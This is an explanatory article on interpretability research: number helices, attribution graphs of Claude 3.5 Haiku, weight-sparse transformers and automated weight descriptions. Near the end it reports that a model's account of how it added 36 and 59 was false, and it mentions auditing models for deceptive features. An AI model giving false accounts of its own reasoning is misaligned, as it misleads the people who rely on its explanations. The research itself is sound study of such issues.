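Much of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers described different things. The circle with a period of 10 holds the last digit, which Claude 3.5 Haiku handles in one path. The steadily growing part of the helix holds the rough size, which the model handles in the other. A neuron that is active for answers between 150 and 180 would fit the rough path, and a neuron that responds to even numbers could get its information from the circle with a period of 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons rise and fall with the periods of the helix.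 GPT-J could therefore represent numbers on a helix while its neurons work as separate rules that use different parts of the helix.

The accounts disagree about how a model combines the last digits. A rotation covers all 100 pairs with one rule, while a lookup table needs a separate entry for each pair or group of pairs. Removing the part responsible for 6 and 9 should therefore affect only a few sums if the model uses a table, but many if it uses a rotation. Nikankin and colleagues ran ablations that come close to this test. Switching off a type of neuron did more damage to the problems it covered, which favours separate rules, but it also damaged other problems, so some of the computation may be shared. Differences between models can't explain the disagreement between these two studies, because both included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

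Researchers also disagree about what counts as an algorithm. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), which is about ordinary sums despite its title, found separate groups of neurons for the digits of an answer in a wide range of models. It presents this as evidence of a structured process beyond heuristics, but acknowledges that nobody has a unified account of how language models do arithmetic.

A collection of heuristics can amount to an exact procedure. If the last digit is always right and the estimate of the total is never off by 5 or more, choosing the number nearest the estimate with that last digit gets every sum right. This includes pairs that never appeared in training, so the procedure meets a reasonable standard for an algorithm. But it doesn't extend to longer numbers as easily as carrying does, because an estimate for numbers in the thousands would have to be much more precise to stay within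 5 of the true total.

### How researchers draw an attribution graph

The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku come from an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output and the connections between them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make one.

They begin by training a replacement model, in which a large set of features takes over from the MLP neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream in one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

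$$f^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} f^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $f^{\ell}$ is the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation of the original MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises activating many features at once. The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The attention heads are unchanged.

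For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded many easy cases, because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model. They add the difference between each original output and its imitation as an error term, and they fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

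With attention fixed, simple arithmetic describes the influence of one feature on another:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ the weight of its connection to the later one. If one feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4, it contributes 0.8. If two others contribute 0.5 and −0.3, the later feature receives 1.0 in total, and it becomes active if that is above its threshold.

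About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning keeps those that most influence the output. It typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand and label each group.

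For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the simplified graph leads from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin". A direct shortcut also leads from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested the longer route in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model can therefore look up a capital using a state that it worked out itself, although the small networks trained on invented facts often failed at this kind of combination. The experiment doesn't show whether the model could do the same with obscure facts.

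### What the graph leaves out

An error term affects later features, but its own causes can't be traced, so any path that leads to one stops there. The graphs also don't show why attention heads attend to particular tokens. When Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in French, part of the effect seems to depend on features that change where heads attend, and the graph can't show that influence. The name circuit in GPT-2 small also depended heavily on steps that change where heads attend.

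The features may also reflect the method used to find them. Its training penalises having many features active at once, which favours features that each respond to a narrow set of cases. This could make arithmetic look more like a lookup table than it is in the original model. The experiment with the journal shows that the feature for 6 and 9 has real effects, but not that the original model stores each entry separately.

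The graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that their published examples are a biased sample. They found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, either the model hadn't planned a rhyme or the replacement model had no features for the planned words.

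In two medical examples, the graph explained one answer more clearly than the other. In the first prompt, a pregnant patient had high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and the model suggested asking about her vision. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. In the second prompt, a tired and breathless patient had swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The graph didn't make clear whether the model was comparing possible diagnoses or had simply learned that chest pain is an urgent symptom.

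### A record of one run

The code of a software function describes what it does for every valid input. An attribution graph is closer to a debugger's record of one run, because it describes what happened on a single prompt. The active features, attention patterns and errors change with the prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected replacement to an approximation that is accurate only near one point. Near $x = 3$, the line $9 + 6(x-3)$ is a good substitute for $x^2$. It gives 9.6 at $x = 3.1$, where $x^2$ is 9.61, but only 51 at $x = 10$, where $x^2$ is 100. Similarly, a graph for 36 + 59 may be accurate for that sum but misleading for another prompt.

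The replacement model does have weights that stay the same for all prompts, and Ameisen and colleagues tried to read them directly. Interference often made these weights harder to interpret than the graphs. When features share neurons, a weight can connect two features that are rarely active together, and the weight alone isn't enough to distinguish this connection from one that matters. Reading the weights directly did work for the addition of small numbers.

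Another way to generalise is to test a feature on many inputs. Lindsey and colleagues plotted the activity of their addition features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For those sums, a plot shows exactly when a feature is active, much as a table of test results does for a software function. This was possible because addition has two inputs that are easy to vary, whereas nobody can list every prompt that calls for a medical diagnosis.

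A feature can also be general even if nobody has fully described the circuits it belongs to. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" compared paragraphs with their French and Chinese translations and counted the features active on both versions. The middle layers shared more features than the first and last ones, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than a smaller model, especially between languages with different writing systems. This fits the idea that larger models merge duplicate features, but the comparison covers only two models, and a shared feature doesn't guarantee a shared procedure.

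### Training models to be readable

Gao and colleagues did without a replacement model by training transformers with very few nonzero weights. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer. They also limited activations so that about one in four was nonzero.

Gao and colleagues then tested the models on 20 simple Python tasks and searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do each one. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark needs only nine connections, but its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network. A reader who didn't know the task would have to make sense of the other 32 as well. Gao and colleagues think that might be possible here, but they are more doubtful about the circuit for nested lists,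 whose six channels have 283 connections.

A third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. When the program creates the variable, one attention head copies its name to the token that shows its type. When the variable appears again, another head uses the name to find that token and copies the type. An induction head finds a repeated word in a similar way. The researchers describe their account of this circuit as partial.

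Setting more of a model's weights to zero makes its circuits easier to read, but it increases the loss if the total number of weights stays the same. Larger sparse models can be both more capable and easier to read, but Gao and colleagues haven't been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Sparse models also need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Better training methods could reduce some of that, but the researchers don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

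### Whether ordinary models contain the same circuits

The sparse models show that a network can learn language-like tasks with readable circuits, but not that ordinary networks use the same ones. Ordinary networks needed much larger circuits at the same loss. Forcing weights to zero also makes a network of a given size less capable, so an ordinary network probably gains something from its dense connections.

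Some evidence suggests that sparse and ordinary models share a mechanism. Like the sparse model, ordinary models of similar ability had difficulty with long nested lists, and both kinds of model tend to predict the same tokens poorly. However, two networks could share these weaknesses for different reasons.

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. In one test, they gave the ordinary model a string that began with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark, and translated the change back through the bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A test with a signal for lines of code that should end in a colon showed a weaker effect.

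These experiments show that the ordinary model represents the type of mark in a way the bridge can find, but not that it computes or uses that information with nine connections. Both models had only four layers. The researchers trained the sparse model to correspond to the ordinary one, so the two didn't develop their similarity independently. Gao and colleagues present the results as preliminary and allow that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

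### Having a language model describe the weights

Explaining circuits by hand is slow, even in sparse models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) automated the narrower task of describing when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, find the places in a text where the predictions change most, and show those places to a language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, which writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule might be "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

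To test a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies and measure how much of the damage disappears. Then they do the opposite:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{not rule}} - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}$$

$L_0$ is the loss of the complete model, and $L_{\text{off}}$ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. $L_{\text{rule}}$ is the loss with the weight present only where the rule applies, and $L_{\text{not rule}}$ is the loss with it present only elsewhere. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.002, so recovery is 0.8. Restoring it only elsewhere reduces the increase to 0.009, so the inverse is 0.1.

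A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. The last condition excludes rules such as "always". The researchers then checked the winning rules on text that the language model hadn't seen:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python | 37.3% | 15.0% |
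| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover a sample of nonzero weights in MLP layers. The two story models have the same architecture and training text, so comparing them gives good evidence that sparsity makes individual weights easier to describe. The fall from 12.0% to 0.4% in Pythia-70m shows how easily an automatic method can produce an explanation that fits only the examples it came from. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had reliable descriptions.

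Low scores for ordinary models don't show that those models lack readable parts, because a single weight in a model with superposition may serve many purposes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to use their method on frontier models once researchers have better units for describing them, possibly the pieces that parameter decomposition produces. Gao and colleagues likewise suspect that the main obstacle to automation is a lack of suitable units. Knowing when a weight matters is also not enough to specify an algorithm, which would have to include what the weight contributes and how other parts use the result.

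### How much explanation is enough

These studies report shares of very different things:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Arithmetic performance that the circuit preserves in Llama 3 8B | 96% |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Performance preserved with formulas for important neurons in GPT-J | About 75% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Next tokens that the replacement gets the same as an 18-layer model | 50% |
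| Lindsey and colleagues | Prompts for which the method gives satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% |
| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | Sampled weights with a reliable description in a sparse Python model | 15% |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | Training compute at which a small model had the loss that its needed pieces now reach | About 12% |

None of these figures is the share of a large language model that people understand. The 96% measures how well the circuit works, whether or not anyone knows what its neurons do. The 25% depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as satisfying.

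High percentages can also hide a large gap in understanding. A simple calculation shows how an explanation of GPT-4 could score 98% and still perform only as well as GPT-3.5, the concern raised in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. Suppose a baseline that knows only word frequencies has a loss of 7, an older model has a loss of 2.1 and a newer one has a loss of 2. An explanation of the newer model that reaches a loss of 2.1 accounts for

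$$\frac{7 - 2.1}{7 - 2} = 98\%$$

of its advantage over the baseline, yet performs no better than the older model.

Even familiar components can be only partly understood. Participants in the same dialogue estimated that replacing an induction head with code that only completes repeated text would recover perhaps 10 to 20% of the head's effect on the loss. A better-understood head in GPT-2 small lowers the scores of tokens that the model would otherwise copy from earlier in the text. That description accounted for 77% of the head's effect, but a more specific version accounted for only 30 to 40%.

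One participant replied that explaining an important part of a model may still be enough, and in some cases it has been. Gao and colleagues didn't understand the whole of their Python model, but they knew that one circuit averages a signal from opening brackets. They predicted that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would confuse the model, and it did close a simple list as though it were nested. Tracing how a language model added 36 and 59 likewise showed that the model's explanation of its own method was false, which matters to anyone who relies on such explanations.

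Lindsey and colleagues also found a possible reason why models sometimes reply that they don't know an answer and sometimes invent one. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, features for "can't answer" are active, apparently because they are active by default whenever a user asks a question. The researchers hypothesise that features for familiar people suppress these "can't answer" features. If so, a model could invent an answer about someone whose name is familiar but about whom it has little other information. Developers could test that prediction without understanding the rest of the network.

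Ruling out every dangerous behaviour is much harder. Even the participant who defended partial explanations accepted that listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one would probably require a standard of about 99.9%.

The sceptical participant suggested a more demanding test of usefulness. Researchers would choose a task on which a large model is much better than a small one, extract an explanation from the large model and add it to the small one. If this closed 80% of the gap in performance, the explanation would have to contain much of what makes the large model better.
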